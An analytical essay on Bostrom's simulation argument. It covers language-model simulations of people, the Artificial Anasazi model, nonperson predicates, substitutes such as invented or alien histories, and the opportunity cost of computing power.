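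These systems come closer to simulating ancestors than any others that exist, but they are still far from doing it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, warns that a model of old texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. The surviving texts are also a biased sample. A model trained on newspapers from 1913 has plenty of evidence about editors but very little about farm labourers who could not write. *Chronologic* therefore asks models only for answers that a certain kind of person might have given, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, and not for the answers of a particular individual.

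The shortage of text will last. Talkie's 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, already include much of what was easy to collect. A future civilization with a planet-sized computer could scan every archive, but it could not interview anyone from 1913. Interviews made simulations of Americans much more accurate, so imitation from text should work less well for ancestors than for contemporaries. People who lived before writing left no text to imitate, so a civilization curious about them would need another method, perhaps simulating their brains and surroundings.

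### What present practice implies for mature civilizations

People began simulating one another almost as soon as language models made it possible. Separate groups did so for different purposes, among them political scientists, a toothpaste manufacturer and students of old languages. This early interest makes the second alternative harder to believe. If mature civilizations abstain because they have lost interest in simulating people, ours will have to lose an interest that it already has and that is profitable.

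A civilization could stay interested in simulating people without ever running an ancestor simulation. Colgate-Palmolive wants to know which product people will buy. It would presumably pay for a more accurate simulated customer, but it has no reason to pay extra for a conscious one. It also simulates living people, because they are the ones who buy toothpaste. A company in a mature civilization would want to simulate its own customers, who might be nothing like us.

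Researchers have a further reason to prefer simulated people who are not conscious. Li and Ji mention that language models let them study situations that would be unethical to study with real people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), which reports 9,115 model runs, lists ethics approval as "not applicable" because the study involved no human participants or animals. If simulated people could suffer, experimenting on them would raise much the same objections as experimenting on real people.

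The preference for cheap models is weaker evidence. Today's researchers pay for every request to a language model, so they would economize even if they wanted much more detail, while a mature civilization could run simulations too detailed for them. The improvements so far are stronger evidence, because they have come from better information about people, not from imitating the brain. Interviews helped, and so did further training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from earlier experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better. If this continues to work, researchers may never need to simulate a brain to predict behaviour. In the economic games, however, interviews did not make the agents less calculating,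 and training made them too generous. If such failures persist, some researchers might try a more detailed simulation.

The evidence should therefore change our view only a little, because we would expect to see much the same thing at this stage whether or not a civilization later ran ancestor simulations. Suppose we begin with even odds that a civilization like ours will eventually run many of them. Suppose also that 95 percent of the civilizations that do so first go through a period of running unconscious simulations that take little computing power, and that 80 percent of those that abstain go through one too. Finding ourselves in such a period raises the probability from 50 percent to about 54 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would also raise the probability only slightly, unless abstaining civilizations rarely simulated people at all.

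All of this assumes that language-model agents are not conscious. If some future version were conscious and nobody realized it, a civilization that saw nothing wrong with simulating unconscious people could unknowingly create huge numbers of conscious ones, and it would see no moral reason to stop. In 5,000 simulated years, a billion such agents would live through as much experience as all of human history contains. It is doubtful that they would count as people like us, since a mind made of a file of memories and a shared language model might have experiences very unlike a human's.

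## Whether simulators would use cheaper models without consciousness

Today's researchers simulate voters and shoppers without setting out to create conscious ones, and a mature civilization might treat its ancestors the same way. The substitution argument holds that this is what most civilizations would do. It has four premises:

1. Simulators want something from a simulated past, either answers to questions or experiences such as a visit or a story.
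2. A model without conscious inhabitants can supply these equally well.
3. Such a model needs less computing power, and running it harms nobody.
4. Simulators with two equally good methods use the one that costs less and raises fewer objections.

If the premises are true, civilizations rarely create conscious simulations of their ancestors. The argument does not depend on civilizations losing interest in such simulations or banning them, and it could apply to any civilization, whatever its history.

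Computing power may be so plentiful that unconscious models would save only a tiny share of it, but even a tiny saving is reason enough to use them if consciousness adds nothing the simulators want. The third premise is less secure because it leaves out the work of designing such a model. Someone has to find out which parts of a brain the model can omit, and copying the whole brain might take less ingenuity. Most of the dispute, however, is about whether unconscious models can do the same job as conscious ones.

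### A valley of simulated households

Archaeologists have already simulated real ancestors using a few rules for each. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) describes Artificial Anasazi, a program that recreates a valley of 96 square kilometres in Arizona where ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples farmed maize until about 1300. The researchers used tree rings, pollen and soil deposits to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

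The program treats a household of five as a single agent that eats 800 kilograms of maize a year. Every April it adds the household's stored grain to the expected harvest. If the household has 300 kilograms in storage and expects 450, it is 50 kilograms short and has to move to the nearest free plot that could feed it, or leave the valley if there is none. When a daughter grows up, she can start a new household.

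These rules require very little computation. Even if the program used a million operations to simulate a household of five for a year, simulating their brains for that year would take about 10^16 times as many operations, using Bostrom's lowest estimate.

Axtell and colleagues adjusted eight numbers, including the average harvest and the range of ages at which households die out, to best fit the archaeological record. The simulated population then rose and fell much as the real one did, though it was too small for the first 200 years and somewhat too large at its peak just after 1100. Like the real settlements, the simulated ones clustered along the boundaries between farming zones and moved north.

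The program did not reproduce the valley's complete abandonment around 1300. The real inhabitants all left, but some of the simulated ones stayed in the north, where the land could still have fed them. Axtell and colleagues suggest that the last inhabitants may have left for social reasons, and mention disease as another possible factor.

Much of the program's success had little to do with its model of human behaviour. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt it and found that the match with the population record depends on two numbers that adjust how many households the valley could feed. The rules for household behaviour improve the match only modestly over assuming that the valley was always full.

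The program's rules for where households farmed may also have been wrong. In *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) used a computer to evolve new rules from nine factors that might have influenced this choice. Land quality and the presence of other households mattered more than distance, and rules that reflected this matched the record better than the nearest-plot rule. The original program therefore produced a roughly accurate population even though it probably misrepresented how households chose where to farm.

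### How faithful a simulation has to be

Greene argues that simulated people will behave as real people would only if the computations that govern them nearly match those of a human mind. Given substrate-independence, a system that performs those computations is conscious. If Greene is right, a simulation that has to reproduce human behaviour in full cannot use unconscious models of people.

Many purposes don't require simulating minds. A simulator who wants to know a valley's population, or how often a certain kind of crisis leads to war, needs accurate totals, and the Artificial Anasazi model shows that these can come from something far simpler than a mind. But a model can produce the right totals and still be useless for working out what would have happened under different conditions.

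Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, call a model "phenomenal" if it reproduces a pattern without representing what causes it, and argue that such models cannot test counterfactual scenarios. They quote an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales multiply numbers correctly, though most people don't multiply that way. The sticks would not help predict which mistakes tired people make. Similarly, if the Artificial Anasazi model has the wrong rule for choosing farm plots, it may wrongly predict what households would have done if raiders had made isolated farms dangerous.

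Zhao and colleagues consider Artificial Anasazi a plausible explanation because evidence supports its assumptions. They also say that the model reproduces the abandonment of the valley, but Axtell and colleagues contradict this. A better model would have to include the missing cause, though it still might not have to simulate a brain, since Zhao and colleagues accept that an explanation can leave out details below the level that matters to the question. If the last households left because their neighbours were leaving, a rule that makes households leave when their neighbours do might reproduce the abandonment, and adding it would not make the simulated households any more conscious.

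Greene's argument is stronger when a simulator needs individuals who act like humans in every situation, even ones nobody foresaw. A short list of rules could not produce all of a 1914 statesman's letters, jokes and changes of mind. Yet identical behaviour doesn't logically require identical computation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block's example therefore shows only that a system could in principle behave like a human without thinking like one, and leaves open whether any practical system could.

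Language-model agents can already hold ordinary conversations, though their computations are very unlike a brain's. According to Zhao and colleagues, in 22 of 35 studies in an earlier review of simulations using such agents, researchers judged the results mainly by whether they seemed believable. That standard would suit someone who needs only convincing company, but not a historian.

A simulator might also care about the inner lives of the people in the simulation. A historian who wants to know how a conscript felt in 1914 might be satisfied with an accurate description, which an unconscious model could perhaps produce. If she wants someone to actually have those feelings, an unconscious model cannot replace the conscript, though a visitor who lived the conscript's life in the simulation could.

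### Processes that have no shortcut

Computational irreducibility might partly support Greene's claim. A process is computationally irreducible if its result can't be found substantially faster than by going through its steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million is reducible, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, without the additions.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who introduced the term in the 1980s, illustrates irreducibility with Rule 30, a program that repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. From a single black cell, these rules produce a pattern that looks random. Predicting the middle cell's colour after a million steps appears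 to require running nearly the whole process.

If human brains were irreducible in this sense, predicting exactly what one person would do over the next ten years would take about as many steps as that person's brain performs in that time, so a model that used much less computation could not do it. But a group can be predictable even when its members are not. Nobody can predict how one toss of a fair coin will land, but a million tosses will almost certainly produce between 49.8 and 50.2 percent heads.

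Historians would not need exact predictions of individuals, since they can only sample possible pasts. If a ruler would have chosen war in 30 percent of similar crises, a model in which he chooses war equally often might be good enough, even if it can't predict his decision in any particular crisis.

Irreducibility also concerns how many steps a computation takes, while consciousness is supposed to depend on how the computation is organized. A different computation might take as many steps and produce the same behaviour without being conscious. A shortcut also need not eliminate consciousness. Bostrom expects the brain to contain much microscopic redundancy to compensate for unreliable neurons, so more reliable hardware could do the same work with fewer operations. A simulated mind could therefore need much less computation than a detailed copy of a brain and still be conscious.

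### Worlds with only a few conscious people

Simulators could make some people conscious and surround them with shadow people, who are not. Turchin and colleagues consider a simulation of the years before advanced AI in which only the people who might affect the outcome are conscious, perhaps about 1,000 of them. In a world of nine billion, that would reduce the conscious population by a factor of nine million.

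At the extreme, a simulation could contain only one conscious person, which Bostrom calls a "me-simulation". A complete history contains about 100 billion conscious lives, so most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if there were more than about 100 billion of them for every complete history. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations centred on one person to be especially common because they need less computing power. They could be right even if most simulated people lived in complete histories.

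Me-simulations may also be an inefficient way to create conscious people. Suppose someone meets 10,000 people during her life, and simulating each of them as a shadow person takes a thousandth of the computation her own mind does. Together, the shadow people would take ten times as much computation as she does, or 100 times as much if each took a hundredth. A complete history avoids this extra computation because its conscious inhabitants meet one another.

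Nobody knows how much computation simulators would save by using shadow people. Bostrom doubts that shadow people would necessarily need much less computation than conscious people, and says it is not even obvious that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. A shadow person who only sells someone a newspaper would need very little detail, but a shadow husband would have to remain convincing for decades.

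Simulators could also leave out parts of a conscious person's life. Bostrom mentions that they could skip an interval and supply false memories of it, and Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent AI could turn off experience during intense pain. Either method would reduce the amount of conscious experience without reducing the number of conscious people.

### A test for models that are not people

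Simulators can be sure that a model that takes less computing power harms nobody only if they know it isn't conscious. In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that an AI trying to predict people accurately might create people by accident. An accurate model of a woman has to predict what she would say if asked whether she was conscious. The most accurate model might do this by reproducing whatever makes her say yes. If the AI tried trillions of such models and deleted the ones that predicted badly, it could kill trillions of people. The Alignment Forum's *Mindcrime introduction* uses the term "mindcrime" for harm that an AI does inside its own computations.

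Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that assigns 0 or 1 to a computation. It must assign 1 to every computation that is a person, but it may assign either number to anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the computation is not a person, while 1 means only that it might be.

A test that always gives 1 would meet this definition but would never approve anything. A slightly more useful test might give 0 to any program that, like Artificial Anasazi, stores only a few numbers about each household and updates them by simple rules. Simulators could also combine several tests and run any model that at least one of them approved. The hard cases are models detailed enough to replace a human in historical research, and Yudkowsky admits he has no nontrivial test to offer.

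One commenter on his post asks why people would have to solve this problem before building an advanced AI, instead of letting the AI solve it. The reply is that the AI would have to learn enough about consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. LessWrong's *Mindcrime* warns that if an incomplete set of restrictions rules out the most obvious ways of modelling humans, the AI's next best way is unusually likely to be a loophole that creates a person in a form nobody imagined. One alternative is to design AI systems that don't model minds in great detail.

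Without a reliable test for consciousness, a cautious simulator would have to use crude models and give up on questions those models can't answer. A careless simulator might run detailed models, wrongly believing they were unconscious, and create enormous numbers of conscious ancestors. The second alternative could then be false even if every civilization intended to use unconscious substitutes. Mature civilizations would have a very long time to develop such a test, but they would need to understand both consciousness and computers.

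### Purposes that require conscious people

An unconscious model would not serve a simulator who wants to give someone conscious experiences. For example, a perfect imitation of a dead woman that felt nothing would not bring her back. Anyone who wanted to create good lives for their own sake would also need people who could enjoy them. Some visitors to a simulated past might want companions with real feelings, even if they could not distinguish them from unconscious imitations.

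Most of these purposes don't require many ancestor simulations. A civilization has to resurrect its dead only once, and someone who wants to create good lives could create people happier than medieval peasants. A simulation for guests who want conscious companions could include those companions only during short visits and fill the rest of the world with shadow people.

Turchin and colleagues describe a purpose that could require a great many conscious simulations. A benevolent AI might want to protect people from hostile AIs that simulate them to make them suffer. It could run so many better simulations that anyone with a given set of experiences would most likely be in one of those. If the AI also wanted to resurrect the dead, it might simulate the same lives repeatedly and give each person an afterlife. Unconscious models could not achieve this, though Turchin and colleagues question whether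 the idea is feasible or desirable.

### How many conscious ancestors would remain

Suppose that each interested civilization uses a year of one planet-sized computer's time to run complete histories, and then replaces some of them with unconscious models. Suppose also that f_P is 0.1, as before, and that the civilizations do not use the computing power they save to run more conscious histories. The table shows how many conscious histories would remain and how common such civilizations would have to be for most people to be simulated.

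| Share of histories that remain conscious | Conscious histories per civilization | Threshold among mature civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 trillion | 1 in 300 billion |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1 in 300,000 |
| One in a billion | 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| One in a trillion | 3 | No simulated majority |

Even in the last row, about 23 percent of people would be simulated if every mature civilization did this. With a million computers running for a million years, each civilization would run a trillion times as many histories, and the threshold in that row would fall to 1 in 300 billion. If the original number of simulations is large enough, then replacing a large share of them does not make the second alternative true.

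Unconscious models would reduce the number of simulated people more if they replaced conscious simulations for entire purposes, leaving only purposes that need a small, fixed number of runs. Research is the purpose most likely to need billions of runs, and much of it could probably use unconscious models. If conscious simulations were used only for a single resurrection, simulated people would remain a minority however much computing power civilizations had.

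Research might still be a reason to run some conscious simulations, because developers may need them to check whether unconscious models that use less computing power work. If more than one mature civilization in 100 ran 1,000 complete histories with conscious people for this purpose before switching to unconscious models, simulated people would be the majority.

The substitution argument is therefore a good reason to expect far fewer conscious simulated ancestors than the available computing power would allow. But it only weakly supports expecting almost none, because it doesn't apply to simulators who want conscious ancestors for their own sake or who create them by mistake.

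## Counterfactual, fictional and alien histories as substitutes

Simulators who want conscious inhabitants could simulate their own ancestors, people in a world that never existed, or the history of a different species. If nearly every mature civilization preferred the last two options, Bostrom's second alternative would be true as he words it, even if they all ran enormous numbers of conscious simulations.

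### Four kinds of simulated world

A simulation of the actual past follows a civilization's own history as closely as the surviving records allow. Anyone who wants to resurrect the dead, or to visit 2002 to learn what it was like, needs this kind of simulation. If the simulators are our descendants, the inhabitants have experiences like ours, because the simulators modelled them on us.

A counterfactual history takes the real past and changes its initial conditions or chance events. Researchers need this kind of history most. Its inhabitants would have human bodies and psychology, and a simulation of it still counts as an ancestor simulation under Bostrom's looser wording.

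Greene claims that if we live in a simulation of this sort, we can be certain it depicts the past, because our world has not yet invented advanced simulation technology. That follows only if the simulators are studying their own history, since an invented world could also lack the technology.

In an invented world, the simulators make up the geography, the societies and perhaps the laws of nature. Such worlds suit entertainment and art, and someone who wants to create good lives could leave out most diseases. Researchers might also use invented societies to test whether a pattern in human history would hold in them. The people could be very like us or not at all. A simulation of a fictional town where people have ordinary jobs and marriages, like those in many novels, would contain lives like ours, but a simulation with dragons would not, even if people felt ordinary human fear of them.

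The remaining kind is the history of another species, real or merely possible. A superintelligence might run these to predict what its neighbours want, or out of curiosity. Dainton, who credits the suggestion to Bostrom, imagines aliens who understand how matter gives rise to experience and simulate what DNA-based creatures might feel, as part of a general study of possible experiences. Such a simulation would contain people like us if another species, such as intelligent crows, simulated humans, but not if our descendants simulated the crows.

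### Which simulated people count

The simulation argument is about what share of people with "human-type experiences" are simulated, so a simulation doesn't have to repeat real history to count. A simulated woman in a fictional town counts if she has a human mind and nothing we know about our own lives rules out our being in her position. Simulated people who live with dragons don't count, because we know we aren't among them. This second condition comes from Bostrom's comparison with a gene sequence that has no visible effects, where people can estimate their chance of carrying it only from the percentage of carriers in the population. If all carriers had blue hair, people could check in a mirror and wouldn't need the percentage.

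Suppose that simulated people of all kinds outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, and that only one simulated person in a million leads a life like ours. Suppose also that all the unsimulated people lead such lives. Then:

10^9 × 10^-6 = 10^3

Even if simulators gave 99.9999 percent of simulated lives to dragon-fighters, crows and others unlike us, there could still be a thousand simulated people like us for every unsimulated one. In that case, about 99.9 percent of people like us would live in simulations, so including all those other lives would hardly change the result.

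If R is the number of simulated people per unsimulated person and s is the share of simulated people who lead lives like ours, the ratio is R × s. Substitution prevents a simulated majority only when this is less than 1:

s < 1/R

The table shows how small the share would have to be for three of the levels of effort considered earlier. It assumes that one in ten human-level civilizations matures (f_P = 0.1), that every mature civilization runs simulations, and that simulating other kinds of people takes as much computation as simulating humans.

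| Computing time spent by each mature civilization | Simulated people per unsimulated person (R) | Share of human-like lives below which simulated people are a minority |
|---|---|---|
| One planet-sized computer for one second | 10^4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One planet-sized computer for one year | 3 × 10^11 | 1 in 300 billion |
| A million such computers for a million years | 3 × 10^23 | 1 in 3 × 10^23 |

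The assumption that all unsimulated people lead lives like ours is false if aliens exist. *Simulation Argument errors*, a forum discussion, points out that Bostrom's formula counts human-level civilizations on one side and human-type experiences on the other. Most human-level civilizations might belong to species quite unlike us, and their ancestor simulations would add nobody with human-type experiences.

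This turns out to make little difference, because it affects both sides of the comparison. If o is the share of unsimulated people who lead lives like ours, the ratio becomes:

R × s / o

Suppose that one civilization in a thousand is human-like and that every species simulates only its own ancestors. Then s and o are both one in a thousand, and the ratio is still R. A stricter standard of likeness has the same effect. If a life like ours has to include computers, neither simulated nor real medieval peasants count. But invented worlds have no unsimulated originals, so they reduce s and leave o unchanged.

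This reduction multiplies with the one from unconscious models. A planet-sized computer could run 3 trillion complete histories in a year. If only one in a million of these has conscious inhabitants, and only one in a million of those concerns people like us, three remain. With f_P at 0.1, simulated people would then be a minority even if every mature civilization ran such a computer for a year. A million of these computers running for a million years would still leave 3 trillion histories of conscious people like us.

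### How small the share could be

If simulators picked species at random, the share could easily be small enough. Suppose 40 independent yes-or-no features distinguish human life from other possible lives, such as sleeping at night, having two sexes and raising children for many years. About one random combination in a trillion would match all of ours, which is below the threshold for a year's computing.

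But simulators have little reason to choose a history at random. A civilization has detailed records only of its own past, and those records supply working languages, economies and ecosystems that the designers of an invented world would have to create and check for consistency. If designing a realistic simulation takes more effort than running it, as Wehr suspects, this is a real advantage, though a superintelligence might find the design work trivial. Some motives also require simulating the real past, such as wanting to see a dead sister again or to explain the First World War.

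If descendants of people like us set even one in a thousand of their simulated lives in their own history, the share s would be at least one in a thousand among their simulations. For s to be as low as one in 300 billion, they would have to ignore their past almost completely. That is nearly as implausible as their running no conscious simulations at all, and for the same reason, since a few enthusiasts could raise the share above the threshold.

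A tiny share can also be misleading. Suppose that every mature civilization runs 1,000 human histories and later adds a quadrillion invented worlds of the same size. The share of human-like lives falls to one in a trillion, but the 1,000 human histories still exist, and with f_P at 0.1 there are still 100 simulated histories for every real one. Invented worlds reduce the number of simulated people like us only if simulators run them instead of human histories, and simulators who prefer invented worlds may still run some human histories.

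### When the simulators may be strangers

The reasons for expecting ancestor simulations come mostly from what we know about ourselves. People study their history, imagine living in the past and miss their dead, and our descendants might keep some of these interests. If we instead count every simulated person like us, whoever created them, we no longer know what the simulators want. Most of them might never think of creating anything like a human being, and having plenty of computing power would not be evidence that they did.

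Greene likewise groups the idea that we live in some other kind of simulation with ordinary sceptical hypotheses, such as that an evil demon deceives us. Defenders of such hypotheses point out that they might be true and challenge us to explain how we know they are false, but this gives us no reason to believe them. The argument about ancestor simulations instead appeals to everyday beliefs about how our own civilization is likely to develop.

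Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, goes further and rejects the inference for simulations in general. Crawford describes the simulators as advanced beings with "an unknown purpose" and constructs a parallel argument that we are "freak observers", minds that formed by chance in a quantum or thermodynamic fluctuation. Crawford concludes that evidence that simulated people or freak observers exist is no reason to think that one is among them. If that is right, a simulated majority would not justify believing that we are simulated, but mature civilizations would be no less likely to run simulations.

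In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) argues that Bostrom trusts our evidence about computers while assuming that we have no evidence of having real human hands. Simulators could mislead the people they create about physics as easily as about their hands. The true laws of physics might be so restrictive that simulating one person takes a computer the size of a galaxy. The simulators also would not need powerful computers to make us believe that such computers exist, because they could give one observer the experience of reading about them. Birch thinks a simulated person could infer with confidence only that at least one civilization was able to run at least one ancestor simulation.

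Bostrom answers this kind of worry by considering both possibilities. If we are in a simulation, at least one simulation exists, so simulations are possible. If we are not, we can trust our evidence about computers, and the original argument applies. Birch replies that this shows only that either we are simulated or one of the three alternatives holds, which doesn't tell us how confident to be that we are simulated. He adapts Bostrom's example of a gene sequence. Suppose someone is told that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, and learns that only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. If she is a carrier, the real share could be almost anything, so she has no reason to be at least 60 percent confident that she carries it.

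Birch's objection to Bostrom's selective scepticism is weaker for ancestor simulations than for their substitutes. Birch accepts that this scepticism would be defensible if simulated and unsimulated people had equally good evidence about the limits of computation. They probably would in a counterfactual history made for research because, as Greene points out, large changes to the laws of physics would spoil the results. The designers of an invented world have no such reason to keep the real laws. The objection still has some force for ancestor simulations, because simulated people could not check which kind of world they were in.

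When we predict what mature civilizations will do, we can assume that our evidence about physics is accurate, in which case our own descendants are not complete strangers. Losing evidence about motives is a more serious problem for the other civilizations in the interested fraction, which covers all mature civilizations, including any alien ones. We can infer very little about their motives from human nostalgia. The need to predict rivals is a better guide because a civilization could have it whatever its tastes, but it would not usually lead aliens to simulate humans unless they knew of us or searched through a very large number of possible species.

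### Aliens who know about us

Two replies to the objection concern which simulations count. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defines ancestor simulations as simulations of a mature civilization's evolutionary history, but it focuses on them for their scale and complexity, not because they repeat history. By that reasoning, a stranger's simulation of similar scale would matter just as much. Bostrom says that if we live in a simulation, the civilization that built the computer would be our "home" civilization by definition, even if its members resembled some alien species more than they resembled us. These replies let us count strangers' simulations but give no reason to expect any. Bostrom says it is unclear how we could estimate the probability that our simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives.

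Dainton offers a case in which aliens would have both a motive and the information needed to simulate human lives. Humans have been sending radio signals into space for decades. He thinks the first with a suitable wavelength and enough strength for aliens to detect were probably broadcasts from the 1936 Berlin Olympics. An alien listening post within a few dozen light years could pick up talk shows and soap operas, and eventually perhaps a typical human DNA sequence. It could then relay this material to the aliens' home world, where they might use it to run the simulations.

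The aliens would never have to visit Earth, and the signals could take millions of years to reach them, arriving after humanity had died out. Dainton suggests that our extinction might be what interests them. Alien historians could simulate the period before it many times, under different conditions, to learn how humanity could have avoided it.

One such study might be enough to make most humans simulated. Like Saad's simulated centuries, 10,000 versions of our last hundred years would contain as much human life as about 1,800 complete human histories, compared with only one real history. This could happen even if humanity never matured or refused to run simulations. The people in these simulations could be as much like us as any our descendants might create, though on a strict reading of the second alternative these would not be ancestor simulations, because the aliens would not be simulating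 their own ancestors.

The simulations might be less accurate than Dainton supposes. Soap operas contain far more murders and secret twins than ordinary life, and aliens who knew human life only from these shows might not know what to discount. Dainton allows for similar distortion when he imagines aliens experiencing human life as controlled hallucinations in their own brains.

A greater difficulty is that the aliens must be close enough to detect our broadcasts. Matolcsi argued that if expanding civilizations exist, the nearest is probably at least 100 million light years away. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it would be about 4 trillion times fainter at 100 million light years than at 50 light years. Dainton's aliens would therefore need to have placed a listening post near us long before we began broadcasting, or to belong to a nearby civilization that never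 expanded.

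## What else the computing power could be used for

A planet-sized computer could run 100,000 complete human histories in a second, and Bostrom writes that a "minute fraction" of a mature civilization's resources would be enough for a huge number of simulations. In *are we so good to simulate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Katja Grace replies that this doesn't settle whether any civilization would run them. If resources are finite and there are astronomically many possible uses that each require very little, a civilization will pursue only a few of them.

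Bostrom compares the computing power a simulation would need with the total available, while Grace compares the simulation with the other things the same computing power could do. Economists call the value of a resource's best alternative use the opportunity cost of using it. Even a free concert has an opportunity cost for anyone who could have spent the evening earning money or seeing a friend.

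### What one history costs

At Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's computing power, simulating all of human history would take about 10^37 operations and include about 100 billion lives averaging 50 years. The same computing power could run as many lives of the same length of any other kind, as long as the minds needed no more computation than ours. Their designers could leave out famine, smallpox and even minor pains such as toothache. If these lives were on average ten times as good as the historical ones, simulating history would produce only a tenth as much value. A civilization could therefore think human history was good overall and still see no reason to run it again.

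Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives a large civilization could support. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, and that each could power a computer performing 10^42 operations per second. With 10^17 operations per second for each brain:

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once

He concludes that each century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 for each second.

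These computers could run a complete history in a billionth of a billionth of a second, but the same computing power could run 100 billion other lives instead. Whether a civilization gives more weight to the short time used or to the number of lives displaced depends on how much it values having more of what it already has.

### Values that favour a single best use

Suppose a civilization divides its computing power between happy lives and ancestor simulations. Let x be the amount it spends on happy lives and y the amount it spends on simulations, both measured in complete histories, so that one unit is 10^37 operations. If value rises in proportion to computing power:

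value = x + b × y

Here b is the value of a simulated history divided by the value of the happy lives that the same computing could support. If b is 0.9, computing moved from happy lives to simulations produces 10% less value, so the civilization does best by running no simulations. More computing power doesn't change this. Even if b were 0.999 and the civilization could run 3 trillion histories in a year on one planet-sized computer, it would still run none.

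On some familiar moral views, more resources are always useful. For example, a utilitarian who counts each additional happy life as much as the one before would always want to create more. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) expect the value a civilization can produce to keep rising with its resources, possibly more than proportionally. If it did rise more than proportionally, that would be a further reason to concentrate everything on one project.

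But a civilization with proportional values spends everything on simulated histories if b is above 1. Suppose only one mature civilization in a trillion has such values, and it uses a million planet-sized computers for a million years. It would run 3 × 10^24 histories. With f_P at 0.1, as before, there would be about 300 billion simulated histories for every real one.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much future computing will go to ancestor simulations. It measures computing by the amount of experience produced and suggests a share of one in 10,000, because there might be a 0.05 percent chance that advanced civilizations devote 20 percent of their computing to these simulations (0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.0001). Someone could accept this average and still be 99.95 percent confident that advanced civilizations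 run no ancestor simulations, so the average is little help in estimating how many civilizations run none.

For simulations of the period just before a species settles space, the estimated share falls to one in a million, though the true share could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15. All the experience on Earth over the next century or two may be less than 10^-30 of what an average civilization's computers will produce. Even a share of 10^-15 would then give at least a quadrillion years of simulated experience for every real one.

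A civilization that doesn't value simulating history for its own sake might still do it to get more of what it does value. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might run such simulations to predict what its rivals will do. *Our Reality* expects it to leave most of the detail out of these simulations to save resources for making paperclips.

With all the computing power in Bostrom's supercluster for a year, about 3 × 10^62 operations, an advanced civilization or superintelligence could still run up to 3 × 10^16 complete histories without a net loss if they made the rest of its computing one part in a billion more productive. It would run them only if unconscious models could not provide the same information.

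### Values with diminishing returns

People rarely value things in strict proportion to their quantity. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. He adds that this could change if technology let people use their wealth to expand their minds and prolong their lives, because those benefits might not level off.

To see what difference diminishing returns make, suppose that each doubling of a large project adds the same amount of value:

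value = ln(1 + x) + w × ln(1 + y)

The weight w measures how much the civilization cares about simulated histories compared with its main project. Another unit of computing adds about 1/(1 + x) to the value of the main project, or w/(1 + y) to the value of the simulations. The civilization does best when these two gains are equal.

Suppose that w is one billionth and that the civilization has one planet-sized computer for a year. If it used all its computing power for the main project, the last unit would add only about one part in 3 trillion. The first simulated history would add almost a billionth, thousands of times as much. The civilization would therefore run about 3,000 histories before the two returns were equal. If more than one mature civilization in 300 did the same, most people would be simulated.

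The result changes if only the simulations have diminishing returns:

value = x + b × ln(1 + y)

Now each additional unit spent on happy lives always adds 1. The return on simulated histories starts at b and falls to 1 when y reaches b − 1. If b is 1,000, the civilization stops at 999 histories, however rich it becomes. If b is less than 1, it runs none, even though it would enjoy having some. Bostrom makes a related point about moral views that value diversity as well as happy lives. Diversity may grow more slowly as the population increases, but delaying space settlement is still an enormous loss if another significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of lives.

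The table compares the three cases.

| How value rises with computing power | Histories run with one computer for a year | With a million computers for a million years |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion for both uses (b = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion for happy lives, diminishing for histories (b = 1,000) | 999 | 999 |
| Diminishing for both (w = one billionth) | 3,000 | 3 × 10^15 |

A mild interest in the past therefore leads to simulations only if the alternatives also become less attractive as the civilization does more of them. Even then, Grace's objection has some force, because there may be a huge number of alternatives. If 10^15 different projects were each as appealing and as large as a simulated human history, a civilization with one computer for a year could complete at most 0.3% of them. With a million computers for a million years, it could complete each one 3 billion times. Her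 objection therefore requires the number of equally attractive projects to be enormous even compared with the budget.

Human history might also stand out among the possible subjects of simulation. One commenter on *are we so good to simulate* argues that if we are the simulators' ancestors, they will be extremely interested in us. Another commenter guesses that ancestor simulations of the transition to AI might account for less than a trillionth of everything that exists, weighted by importance. A trillionth of the computing power in Bostrom's supercluster could still run a million complete histories every second.

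Grace also asks why a civilization would devote far more resources to simulated people who are mistaken about where they are than to minds in touch with the real world. It wouldn't have to, because, as with invented worlds, simulated people like us could be a tiny share of all digital minds and still far outnumber the real people of the past.

### Civilizations with many owners

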